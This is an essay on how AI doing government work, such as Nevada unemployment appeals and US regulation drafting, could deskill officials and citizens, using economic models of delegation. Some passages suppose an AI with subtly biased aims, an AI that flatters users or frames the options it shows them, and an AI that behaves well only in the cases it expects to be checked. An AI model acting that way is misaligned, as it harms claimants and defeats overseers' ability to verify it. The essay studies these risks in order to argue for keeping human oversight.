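# Human Expertise When AI Performs Governance Tasks: Incentives, Dependence and Deskilling

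## What does it mean for AI to govern, and which human expertise is at stake?

Governments have begun to give artificial intelligence (AI) work that officials, judges and legislators used to do, such as advising ministers, drafting regulations, assessing claims and writing rulings. If AI systems come to do this work better than people, people will get less of the practice that builds expertise and have less reason to acquire it. The problem is partly economic, since it is unclear who would pay for a skill that is seldom used, and partly psychological. It also raises an old philosophical question about whether people under a good ruler need any competence of their own.

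Unemployment appeals in Nevada show the problem on a small scale. When someone appeals a decision about benefits, a state-employed referee holds a hearing, reads the documents, checks the law and writes a ruling. In early 2026 the state's employment agency was preparing to hand everything after the hearing to a Google-run tool. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a referee takes between ten minutes and several hours. The referee must then sign the ruling. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, reports that the tool is in use and that claimants cannot opt out.

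The contract sets a success rate of 90 per cent, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the tool at times cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked documents. The agency's director says that both faults are fixed. But noticing them took people who had looked up the right law many times themselves, so the tool is measured against the skill of the staff whose work it takes over.

As the tool becomes more accurate, referees will find errors less often. The agency estimates that a review adds between ten and thirty minutes to each case. A referee who spends thirty minutes on every draft would find one error for every five hours of checking at 90 per cent accuracy, every fifty hours at 99 per cent, and every five hundred at 99.9 per cent. Even a diligent referee's attention can drift under those conditions. Referees also write fewer rulings themselves when the tool drafts them. In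 *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, Okemwa quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, who doubts that the tool can save much time unless the review is "very cursory". Shah is right about simple cases, because five minutes of drafting plus ten of review is longer than the quickest rulings took by hand.

An essay in Social Europe argues more generally that whenever an AI system performs a task, people don't exercise the capacity the task would have required, so the same help that gets the task done also erodes their ability to do it. The essay asserts this erosion without measuring it, so its size remains an empirical question. If the mechanism is right, though, better AI systems make the erosion worse.

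### Governance tasks and the people who know how to do them

Governance tasks are the work of running collective affairs. Six kinds cover most of it.

| Task | What the work is | Who holds most of the expertise now |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Working out the options and what each would do | Senior officials, specialist advisers |
| Drafting | Turning a decision into a workable law or regulation | Agency lawyers and rule writers, legislators and their staff |
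| Administering | Applying rules to cases in bulk, such as tax returns and benefit claims | Front-line officials |
| Adjudicating | Deciding disputed cases and giving reasons | Judges, tribunal members, appeal referees |
| Negotiating | Finding terms that parties with different interests will accept | Senior officials, diplomats, legislators |
| Setting aims | Choosing what collective action is for, and what to give up for it | Citizens and the legislators they elect |

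The expertise varies considerably from row to row. A rule writer needs to know the subject, the existing statutes and the case law, most of which is in print. A referee also has to judge whether a witness is credible. Citizens have no formal qualification for setting aims, but they know how a policy affects their own lives and which losses they would accept.

Some of the knowledge is spread across an institution's staff. The *Social Europe* essay describes a ministry or a court as accumulated judgement about, for example, which argument will persuade which minister or which line in a budget hides a real problem. Much of this is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for know-how that people have but cannot fully write down. Colleagues pass it on by working together, so an institution can lose it even if it keeps all its files.

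### What governments use AI for in 2025 and 2026

Adoption is broad but, in most places, still shallow. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the official inventory of US federal AI uses grew from 1,757 entries in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, but agencies had deployed or piloted only about half of the 2025 entries. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* sorts 200 cases from many countries into eleven government functions. Most of the cases are in public-facing services and internal operations, and few are in policymaking. The sample is not representative, and none of the eleven functions corresponds to negotiating or setting aims, so the count does not measure AI use in either.

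Britain tested general office assistance on a large scale in the last three months of 2024, when 20,000 government employees had Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day. This is a rough estimate from a survey with 7,115 replies, in which people picked a range for the time they thought they saved and the analysts took the midpoint. Of those who replied, 82 per cent would not want to go back to working without the tool, and 63 per cent believed their productivity would fall if they lost it. Some worried about dependency in tasks that involve critical thinking. Policy staff found Copilot weak on nuance, though this may not be true of later models.

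AI drafting has gone further in the United States. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The sample document it produced seemed to lack the regulatory text. One employee understood the message to be that staff would "proofread this machine product". According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel wanted "good enough" rules quickly. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

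The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 its government announced that half of its sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it. This gives them a direct incentive to hand work over but none to keep the old skills. By September the Cabinet had approved 32 AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation and recommend what to do, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. These advisers weigh each proposal against national priorities that people have already chosen, so the rulers formally still choose the aims.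 Both documents are the government's own announcements, and neither contains evidence of how well the systems work.

AI that drafts a decision for an official to sign differs from AI whose decisions no person examines. Britain's asylum pilots used AI to assist caseworkers. One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to fifty pages or more, and another searches official notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that the tools saved 23 minutes a case on transcripts and 37 on country research, with no visible change in the quality of decisions. Caseworkers told interviewers that the summaries had not influenced them, but this is weak evidence because people are poor at identifying what shaped their own judgement. A legal opinion covered in 2026 by EIN, an immigration-law information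 service, raises the objection that the tools write new text and so filter what the decision-maker sees.

In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, by contrast, some decisions are now made without an official reviewing them. Since May 2025, an AI tool there has selected income tax returns that need no checking, which are then processed fully automatically (Gestaltende Steuerberatung, *KI in der Steuerveranlagung*, 2026). The pilot began with ordinary employees' returns, and the state wants to free its staff for complicated ones. Full automation does not require AI, however. In Baden-Württemberg, another German state, 18 per cent of cases were fully automated in 2025, all through a risk-management system without AI, according to a government reply to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state parliament. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz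 and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift back to such hand-coded systems, which moved discretion from front-line officials to the people who wrote the software.

Nevada's arrangement formally counts as assistance. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) stresses that referees keep complete authority over every decision. But a referee can sign a decision after half an hour of thought or without any, so the referee may keep formal authority, the right to decide, after real authority, effective control of the outcome, has passed to the tool.

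One estimate suggests that officials will still have plenty to do. *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (Resh, Ming and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score several hundred US federal occupations. AI scored higher on enhancing what staff can do (3.56 on average) than on replacing them (2.38), and even in clerical jobs, staff still handled exceptions and were accountable for the final decision. The scores cover only the near term and rest on a model's reading of job documents. Keeping people for the exceptions also has a drawback, because people learn to recognise an exception by working through a great many ordinary cases, which are the first to be automated.

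### Losing a skill, and never having had it

*Deskilling* happens when a person or organisation loses a skill because a machine or someone else now does the work. A Transportation Department lawyer who has written rules for twenty years would be deskilled if, after five years of correcting Gemini's drafts, she could no longer write a sound rule unaided. *Never-skilling* happens when newcomers don't acquire a skill because automation has taken over the tasks that taught it. Nevada's agency recommends its appeals tool for training new staff, and a referee who starts that way may never write a ruling from scratch. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the researcher Matt Beane, who sees this pattern in software: senior engineers work faster with AI, while juniors lose the work alongside experts that used to teach them. Never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling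 because nobody's performance falls.

*Cognitive offloading* means using an outside aid for mental work one would otherwise do oneself. A caseworker who reads a summary instead of the fifty-page transcript is offloading, which is often sensible. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a referee who is used to the drafts being right might sign one that cites the wrong statute. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, connect these habits to deskilling and argue that AI safety research has neglected the subject. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts at the leading AI conferences found no papers on deskilling.

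*Dependence* is reliance on AI that a person or institution could not end without serious loss. An appeals office would meet this definition if it had let most of its referees go and could no longer clear its cases without AI. The British civil servants who would rather keep Copilot do not yet meet it.

### When relying on a specialist becomes a risk

Any modern state relies on people who know more than the officials they advise. A finance minister cannot check the actuary's tables, and a judge takes the pathologist's word on the cause of death. This is tolerable because a second pathologist is available, non-experts can judge experts by their track records, professional examinations and answers under cross-examination, and the minister can replace the actuary. Reliance on AI becomes dangerous as these protections disappear.

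Government agencies could end up without an alternative if they come to rely on one company's models. Nevada's appeals tool and the Transportation Department's drafting tool both come from Google, and officials in New Hampshire are working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims. A second opinion from the same model adds little because it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Rival suppliers exist, so for now the concern is that procurement may be heading toward a single supplier.

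An inability to judge quality has already done harm. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who won a lawsuit against the state over the cuts, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half Arkansas had "nobody on staff" who could explain how the algorithm worked. He says he eventually worked it out himself. De Liban was the state's opponent in court and his account reflects that, but it shows that a fairly crude algorithm, not just advanced AI, can do harm when no one in the agency understands it.

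Whether an agency can go back to working without AI depends mostly on its staff. In the asylum pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went through the ordinary procedure, which was possible because people who knew the procedure still worked there. The Transportation Department is less well placed. It has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, for reasons unrelated to Gemini. If AI drafting fills the gap, the department will keep issuing rules, and no measure of output will show the loss. The researcher Kai Yao calls the eventual result capacity dissolution, in which outputs continue while people lose the ability to explain, contest or revise them.

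### Three assumptions about the AI

The value of human expertise depends on what the AI is like, and people often argue badly about it because they shift their assumptions about the AI partway through.

In the familiar case, an AI system serves the right aims but sometimes fails. Its reliability (how often it works) falls short of its capability (how good its output is when it does work). Human expertise is useful here because people can catch the errors and take over when the system is down. People who stay able to do the task themselves are a human fallback. This fallback becomes less valuable as failures grow rarer, though a rare failure can still do a lot of damage.

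AI that is capable but may pursue the wrong aims is harder to guard against. An appeals system might cite every statute correctly but decide every doubtful case against the claimant, because its training, its developer or an official seeking savings biased it that way. No single ruling would look wrong, so the system could score almost perfectly on a test like Nevada's, which checks whether each decision is acceptable on its own. To find the bias, someone would have to review hundreds of rulings and know what a fair spread of outcomes would be, which takes more expertise than spotting a bad citation.

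A capable and faithful AI does the work better than any official and serves the aims of the people it governs. This hypothetical case is useful mainly for testing arguments for staying expert. Most practical arguments no longer apply, because the case assumes there are no errors or bad aims. Any remaining reason must rest on something else, perhaps the worth of understanding the rules one lives under, or the need for someone to say what the aims are. In practice, nobody can simply assume that an AI is faithful. A faithful appeals system and a subtly biased one could issue much the same rulings for years, and an agency would need people who understand appeals to tell which one it had.

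## Why would officials stay expert when the AI already knows more?

An agency may need people who understand unemployment appeals, but that doesn't give any particular official a reason to learn about them. Learning takes effort, and an official who expects the AI's draft to be right can usually get the same result without that effort. Economists studied this problem in human organisations long before AI advisers existed. The standard model, from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), covers any boss who has the right to decide but relies on a subordinate who may know more.

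### How much a minister would bother to learn

Suppose a minister has to choose between several policies that look alike until somebody studies them. At least one would do serious harm, so she would rather do nothing than pick blindly. Her best option is worth B to her. She can study the options herself, which gives her a probability E of learning what each would do. The effort reduces her payoff by g(E), which rises more and more steeply as E increases. Her adviser also studies the options and understands them with probability e. But he has his own preferences, so the option he likes best is worth only αB to her on average. The number α, which ranges from 0 to 1, is their congruence, meaning how far the adviser's preferred option also serves the minister.

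If the minister knows the options, she picks the best one and gets B. If only the adviser knows them, she accepts his proposal, since αB is better than nothing. If neither knows, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Learning gets her B, but with probability e she would have had a proposal worth αB anyway, so the real benefit of learning is only B(1 − αe). She should go on until a little more learning costs as much as it brings in:

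B(1 − αe) = g′(E)

Here g′(E) is the marginal cost of learning. As the adviser becomes better informed or better aligned, the left side shrinks, so the minister learns less. She keeps formal authority, but real authority goes to whoever has the information.

If B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2, then E = 1 − αe. When the adviser understands the options half the time (e = 0.5) and congruence (α) is 0.8, the minister learns them with probability E = 0.60, and the adviser's proposal determines the outcome in 20 per cent of cases. If e and α both rise to 0.95, E falls to about 0.10 and the adviser's proposal determines the outcome in about 86 per cent of cases, although the minister keeps the right to decide. The minister's lower effort is rational, and her payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.91.

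The example simplifies the original model in two ways. Aghion and Tirole use a cost curve that rules out complete certainty, while the example's quadratic cost allows it. They also let the adviser choose how hard to work, while the example fixes e, which seems reasonable for an AI. In the original model, a boss can gain by knowing less, because a human subordinate shows more initiative when he expects to be left alone. An AI doesn't need that encouragement, so the minister's ignorance benefits her only by saving her effort.

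The model also covers only one decision at a time. A minister who hasn't studied any policy closely for five years will probably find the next one harder to study. If learning becomes twice as hard for her, E falls from 0.10 to 0.05. A sensible decision to rely on the AI now can therefore make it sensible to rely on it even more later.

### What changes when the draft comes first

So far the minister and her adviser have studied the options at the same time, but Nevada's appeal referees see the AI's draft before they start checking. Aghion and Tirole also cover this case. Once a proposal is on the desk, how often the adviser produces one no longer matters, so e drops out and the minister learns until B(1 − α) = g′(E). With congruence at 0.95, E is 0.05, half its earlier value. They also show that urgency makes the check more cursory, and that a boss responsible for too many decisions endorses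 proposals she would have rejected. An agency that buys AI to clear a backlog is likely to have both problems.

Receiving AI advice before investigating can lead to worse decisions even when the human weighs everything correctly. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much further to investigate. In their example, a treatment helps low-risk patients a little and severe cases a lot, but harms a third group. Without AI, the doctor investigates before choosing. With it, the advice can make one answer look likely enough that she decides without investigating further, and her treatment decisions get worse on average. She still considers herself better off because she has saved effort, but the patient is affected only by the decision. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possible states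 of the world (say, the claimant did or did not commit misconduct), but can when there are three or more. In that case, as the advice becomes more informative, decisions may get worse before they improve.

*Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) models the same sequence more hopefully. The employee produces ideas, and the manager investigates each one before approving it. Their efforts can support each other, as when Steve Jobs kept sending Apple's designers back. How hard the manager looks at an idea depends on what she would lose by approving a bad one. An AI that produced ten times as many drafts would therefore give officials ten times as much to check. But this supports only part of the case for staying expert, because the effort worth spending on each draft falls as the share of bad drafts falls.

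### Officials bear only part of the loss

The minister in these examples bears the whole loss from a bad decision, but few officials do. In the quadratic example, an official who bore half the loss would learn half as much. Voters each bear a tiny share of the loss, so they have even less reason to learn.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In its example, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Compared with doing the task by hand, leaving it to the AI unchecked therefore loses the worker 1.4 units on average and the institution 2.6. A worker who saves more than 1.4 units of effort this way will prefer it to doing the task by hand.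 Workers who are good at checking may prefer to check. But the switch between careful checking and none is abrupt, so two officials of almost equal ability can behave completely differently, and a better AI can leave the institution worse off if it leads enough of them to stop checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about overriding AI advice and proposes paying people a bonus for deciding independently.

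*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a human subordinate in an organisation whose AI may find the best option without him. In the paper's quadratic case, if the worker and the organisation want exactly the same thing, the worker always finds the best option when he works alone. With an AI that finds it half the time, his effort drops by half, and together they find it only 75 per cent of the time. A perfect AI would remove the problem by making him unnecessary, but if the AI is imperfect, the organisation may do better with a deliberately less reliable one. Leaving the final decision to the human can also help, because people work harder when their own choice will stand.

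*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested the prediction that people relax when AI advice improves. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some with algorithmic recommendations of randomly varied quality. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent more time on the résumés and judged them more accurately than those with the better one. This is good evidence for the prediction, but it is less informative about an AI that is far better than the recruiters, since their inattention would then do very little harm.

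People may also care about control for its own sake. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants often kept the right to decide when giving it away would have earned them more, and those in control put in more effort than was worthwhile. Officials may therefore keep learning for longer than Aghion and Tirole's equation suggests. But many subordinates in the experiment put in too little effort, so officials may lose this motive if they stop feeling that the decision is theirs.

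### Discretion and tenure as the reward for expertise

Civil servants choose whether to spend years mastering a policy area. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this choice as a two-period game between a legislature and an official. How a policy turns out depends partly on circumstances that only an expert understands, and the official can become one with time and effort. Much of this expertise, such as mastery of an agency's records system, is useless in other jobs. Outside jobs pay better, and the legislature can't offer bonuses for learning. It can, however, give the official more or less discretion, meaning a wider or narrower range of policies to choose from.

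In Gailmard and Patty's model, some officials, the "zealots", care which policy the government adopts. "Slackers" care only about pay, and they never invest in expertise because it earns them nothing. Zealots invest provided that they will have enough discretion to steer policy and are likely to keep their jobs long enough to use their expertise. The more secure their tenure, the more they are willing to invest. To get this expertise, the legislature has to let policy move towards what the zealots want. If it won't, the result is a "regime of clerkship", in which officials carry out fixed instructions, nobody becomes an expert, and everyone leaves after the first period. No equilibrium of the model includes experts who are indifferent to policy and simply do what the legislature wants.

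The model doesn't include AI either, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from its account of human officials. The legislature tolerates drift only because the official knows something that it doesn't. If an AI supplied that knowledge, the legislature would gain little from giving officials discretion and, by the model's logic, would take most of it away. Zealots would then have no reason to learn or to stay. Higher pay might keep them, but it would also keep the slackers and give neither group a reason to become expert.

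An agency that reduced its staff to proofreading AI drafts could therefore lose both the people likely to become experts and the practice they need to do so. This might happen suddenly. A zealot invests in expertise only if the benefit outweighs the effort, so a gradual loss of discretion could have little visible effect until the benefit no longer did.

The legislature might gladly replace expert officials with an AI that has no policy preferences of its own, because it would offer a neutral competence that human officials can't. If the AI is faithful to the legislature's intent, policy would stop drifting toward officials' own preferences, which is a gain. But if its aims are subtly wrong, the legislature will have replaced officials whose leanings it roughly knew with a system it can't judge, and the people who could have judged it will have left.

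This inference applies mainly to job-specific knowledge. A government lawyer would still have reason to know the law, because other employers pay for that knowledge, but she would have less reason to know why her department abandoned a particular rule ten years ago.

### Expertise as a way to check the adviser

The calculations so far assume that the minister knows how well aligned her adviser is. In practice she has to guess, and how much she learns depends on her guess. If she believes an AI's congruence is 0.95 when it is really 0.5, she expects a payoff of 0.91 but gets about 0.52. If she had known the true congruence, she would have studied the options much more often and got 0.61. The table gives the full results, again with B = 1 and quadratic cost.

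| Chance that the adviser is informed (e) | True congruence (α) | Congruence she believes in | Chance that she learns the options (E) | Cases the adviser decides | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 86% | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 45% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

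Unfounded distrust is just as harmful. A minister who believed that congruence was 0.5 when it was 0.95 would also lose about 0.09, by studying decisions unnecessarily.

A minister can easily overestimate an AI's congruence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that people treat a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and that they prefer and trust models that flatter them. Flattery raises the congruence she perceives without changing the real one. The AI may also choose which options she sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to this case and concludes that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if a manager approves every decision. A minister who carefully compares three options won't notice that a fourth is missing unless she knows the subject.

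An AI that has misread the law will often still produce a confident draft, as Nevada's tool did in tests. This breaks another of Aghion and Tirole's assumptions, that an uninformed adviser admits his ignorance and proposes nothing. The minister then receives a bad proposal instead of none, which lowers the AI's effective congruence. So she needs some way of judging proposals even if the AI has exactly the right aims and only its reliability is in doubt.

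Even a little expertise can help a minister detect an AI whose preferences often differ from hers. Suppose congruence is the chance that the AI and the minister prefer the same option. At an E of 0.10, she can compare her own choice with the AI's in about nine of every hundred decisions. She should expect at most one disagreement in those comparisons if congruence is 0.95, but four or five if it is 0.5, which would soon make her suspicious. Telling 0.95 from 0.90 is much harder and would take her well over a thousand decisions. She would also learn nothing useful from comparing choices with an AI that behaved well only in the cases she was going to examine.

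If the official thinks there is a one in ten chance that the AI's congruence is 0.5 instead of 0.95, a reliable check is worth only about 0.008 per decision, less than one per cent of the value of her best option, because an adviser with a congruence of 0.5 is still useful. The model doesn't include advisers whose preferred option does harm, but it can easily be extended to them. If the bad possibility is instead an AI whose preferred option would harm her as much as the best one would benefit her (a congruence of −1), the same one in ten chance makes the check worth about 0.11, or thirteen times as much. The case for expertise as a check therefore depends heavily on how much damage a misaligned adviser could do. When the AI is perfectly informed and known to be faithful, as in the last row of the table, neither the check nor any other learning has any value.

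### Could rival AIs or outside auditors do the checking?

The minister needn't do the checking herself. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who consults several AI advisers, each misaligned in a different way. In its example, each of a doctor's AI advisers favours its sponsor's drugs, and the biases cancel out if all the companies take part. More generally, if some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own, competition between them can serve her about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser. That condition looks plausible for some questions. On opinion-poll data, a weighted mix of language models' answers matched people's views better than any single model did.

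Government may be a less favourable setting. If every company selling appeals software tunes it to please the agencies that buy it, and those agencies want to save money, all the tools will be biased against claimants and no average of them will be neutral. The version of the result that makes the fewest assumptions also has the user test each AI and keep the one that serves her best, which she can do only if she can recognise good outcomes.

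Having two AIs argue in front of a human is another way to use competition. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a stronger AI. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, so they were still wrong more than four times in ten, where guessing at random would be wrong five times in ten. A single AI arguing for one side, which is closer to how most officials would use an adviser, produced no improvement. Weaker AI judges gained less consistently from debate, although GPT-5.2 was right about 85 per cent of the time before reading it. For catching ordinary errors, another AI may be a better checker than an untrained person.

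AIs tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at between 0.74 and 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. If two AI reviewers each missed one faulty ruling in ten and their errors were independent, both would miss the same one faulty ruling in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.78, both would miss eight in a hundred, so the second reviewer would add very little. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

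Buyers can reduce this problem by choosing models that differ. Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. The pairs whose writing was least alike in structure still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

Human auditors are less likely to share an AI's blind spots, and a few of them can serve many offices. Knowing an AI's congruence was worth only 0.008 of the best option's value to the minister in each decision, but if the same AI makes a hundred thousand comparable decisions, the knowledge is worth 800 times that value. Paying a small team to find out once makes much more sense than asking every official to stay expert enough to do it alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)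 accepts that people can't approve every action an AI agent takes. It recommends that people make decisions at set points chosen by risk and reversibility, review actions in batches and get help from other AIs, with looser controls for agents that prove reliable. Experts still have to choose those points and decide what counts as reliable, though this approach needs fewer of them.

### The case for relying on someone else's competence

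Legislatures have long delegated work to people who know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that American administrative law, which governs public agencies, shows how to do this safely. Congress creates an agency because it doesn't understand a field well enough to regulate it directly. It must give the agency a clear principle to follow, and be explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Courts then check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons, even if they can't tell whether its decision is right. People affected by a new rule can comment on it first, and they often know things that the agency doesn't.

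Caputo would put AI under similar rules. An AI might do the technical work of setting a risk threshold, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. Some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might stay with humans or under their close direction. He also thinks overseeing AI could be easier than overseeing officials, because researchers can inspect an AI's reasoning in ways they could never inspect a person's. He writes about the governance of AI and calls his analysis preliminary, but the argument applies equally to benefits or transport. If Congress never needed to master the subjects it delegated, a minister who studies one decision in ten is in a similar and respectable position.

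This is a good argument against requiring every official to be able to do the AI's job. It doesn't show that a government could manage without human experts, because the legal checks depend on people who know the subject. The companies and citizens who comment on a proposed rule bring their own knowledge, and the losing party can hire an expert and appeal. Arkansas lost in court over its home-care algorithm after one lawyer worked out what it was doing. A judge who knows nothing about a subject can confirm that an AI gave reasons for its decision, but without a knowledgeable opponent to challenge them, bad reasons would pass as easily as good ones if they were well written.

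## Would citizens still learn about politics, and would states still want them to?

The legal checks on delegated power depend on people outside government who know enough to object. Officials are paid to study benefits law, but citizens have to study it in their own time, and in 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that they have hardly any reason to do so. States have still encouraged citizens to learn by paying for schools and holding elections, and one explanation is that states need capable people. If AI did most of the work, states might need capable people much less.

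### Why one voter has little reason to study

Suppose a city is holding a referendum on a road toll. One resident stands to gain £2,000 if the better side wins, and there is one chance in 100,000 that her vote will decide it. Knowing how to vote is therefore worth at most 2p to her. If she values her time at £10 an hour and needs ten hours to work out which side is better, learning takes £100 worth of her time, at least five thousand times what the knowledge is worth to her. Economists use the term *rational ignorance* for a decision not to learn about an issue for this reason.

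The calculation changes if she cares about her neighbours. If 200,000 residents each stand to gain £2,000, the total is £400 million, and a one-in-100,000 chance of securing it is worth £4,000. Ten hours of study would be worthwhile even if she gave other people's gains only a fortieth of the weight she gives her own. Downs's argument is therefore much stronger for selfish voters than for public-spirited ones.

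AI advice also weakens the public-spirited motive. Voters have always used shortcuts, such as party labels and endorsements from groups they trust. An AI that knew the voter's circumstances and the details of the toll would be a far better shortcut. If its advice secured 95 per cent of the benefit, ten hours of study would be worth only another £5 to her and would still cost £100. The minister in Aghion and Tirole's model stopped learning for the same reason.

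### What people learn when they have a vote

Downs's reasoning implies that holding more referendums shouldn't make people much better informed, because a single vote rarely decides a referendum either. Benz and Stutzer (2002), in *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?*, expect that it does make them better informed, for two reasons. First, more information is available before a referendum, because the government, parties and interest groups have to explain a specific proposal to people who can reject it. Second, people talk about the referendum, so being informed benefits a person socially, however unlikely her vote is to affect the result. In the final weeks before Switzerland's 1992 vote on joining the European Economic Area, the argument was almost impossible to avoid, and anyone who knew nothing about it had little to contribute.

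Their first test uses the 1996 Eurobarometer, which asked about 65,000 people in 15 countries ten factual questions about the European Union, such as how many members it had and what its new currency would be called. In the six countries that had held a referendum on the EU, people got 3.82 answers right on average, compared with 3.21 elsewhere. After Benz and Stutzer adjusted for income, education, age and other factors, people in the referendum countries still scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 15 countries to compare, a few unusual ones can easily sway the result.

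The advantage came from countries that had voted in 1993 or 1994. France and Ireland, which had voted in 1992, did no better than countries without a referendum, and Benz and Stutzer infer that the learning fades. But joining the EU could also explain the advantage. Austria, Finland and Sweden had voted on membership and joined in 1995, so people there would have heard a great deal about the EU even without a referendum. In a separate set of surveys, people said they felt better informed after seven of the eight referendums held between 1992 and 1994, though this is weaker evidence of learning than correct answers to questions.

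Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law or on public spending, which allows a comparison within one country. Benz and Stutzer scored these rights from 1 to 6, with Geneva lowest at 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft highest at 5.69. After the 1995 national election, about 7,500 people answered survey questions about how many parties were in the government, who was president, and how many signatures an initiative (a proposal that citizens put to a vote) required. Each extra point on the rights score raised a person's chance of answering one more question correctly by 1.9 percentage points. Going from Geneva's score to Basel-Landschaft's raised it by 7.5 percentage points, about as much as belonging to a political party did.

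This result is fragile. French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have less direct democracy, and allowing for language cuts the effect on knowledge by about half. It also removes nearly all the effect on how much people discussed the election, which was supposed to be one of the main ways they learned. When Benz and Stutzer repeated the analysis on a smaller survey from 2000, the effect on knowledge disappeared. They suggest this may be because the president was exceptionally popular and 84 per cent of people could name him. The cantons' rules had changed little in decades, so well-informed voters are unlikely to have brought them in recently. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether voting rights make people knowledgeable or whether some cantons have a political culture that favours both.

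In *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed*, Shineman (2016) avoided this problem by randomly choosing whom to encourage to vote. She recruited San Francisco residents, mostly through college classes and online job adverts, for two paid surveys before and after the city's November 2011 election. Half of them got help with registering and voting, and a $25 prepaid card that she would activate only if official records showed that they had voted. None of the money depended on what they knew. According to her project report on the research-grant database Grantome, 349 people took part and the encouragement raised turnout by more than 35 percentage points.

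The people she encouraged also knew more afterwards. On scales from 0 to 100, they scored about 12 points higher on the city's unusual voting rules and about 8 points higher on the candidates' party affiliations. They did not become more engaged with politics outside the election. The estimates are imprecise because this comparison included only about 180 people, and the participants were not a random sample of the city. In the other half of the experiment, everyone received a 42-page packet about the candidates and proposals. Encouragement to vote still helped there, but less, because people already knew more.

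The card did not raise the chance that one vote would decide the election. People seem to have learned because they were going to vote and presumably didn't want to do it blindly, a motive that Downs's arithmetic leaves out. This suggests that citizens might keep learning something even if elections came to control very little. But Shineman's voters in 2011 couldn't ask an AI which candidates agreed with them. Someone who can may feel ready to vote without having learned much.

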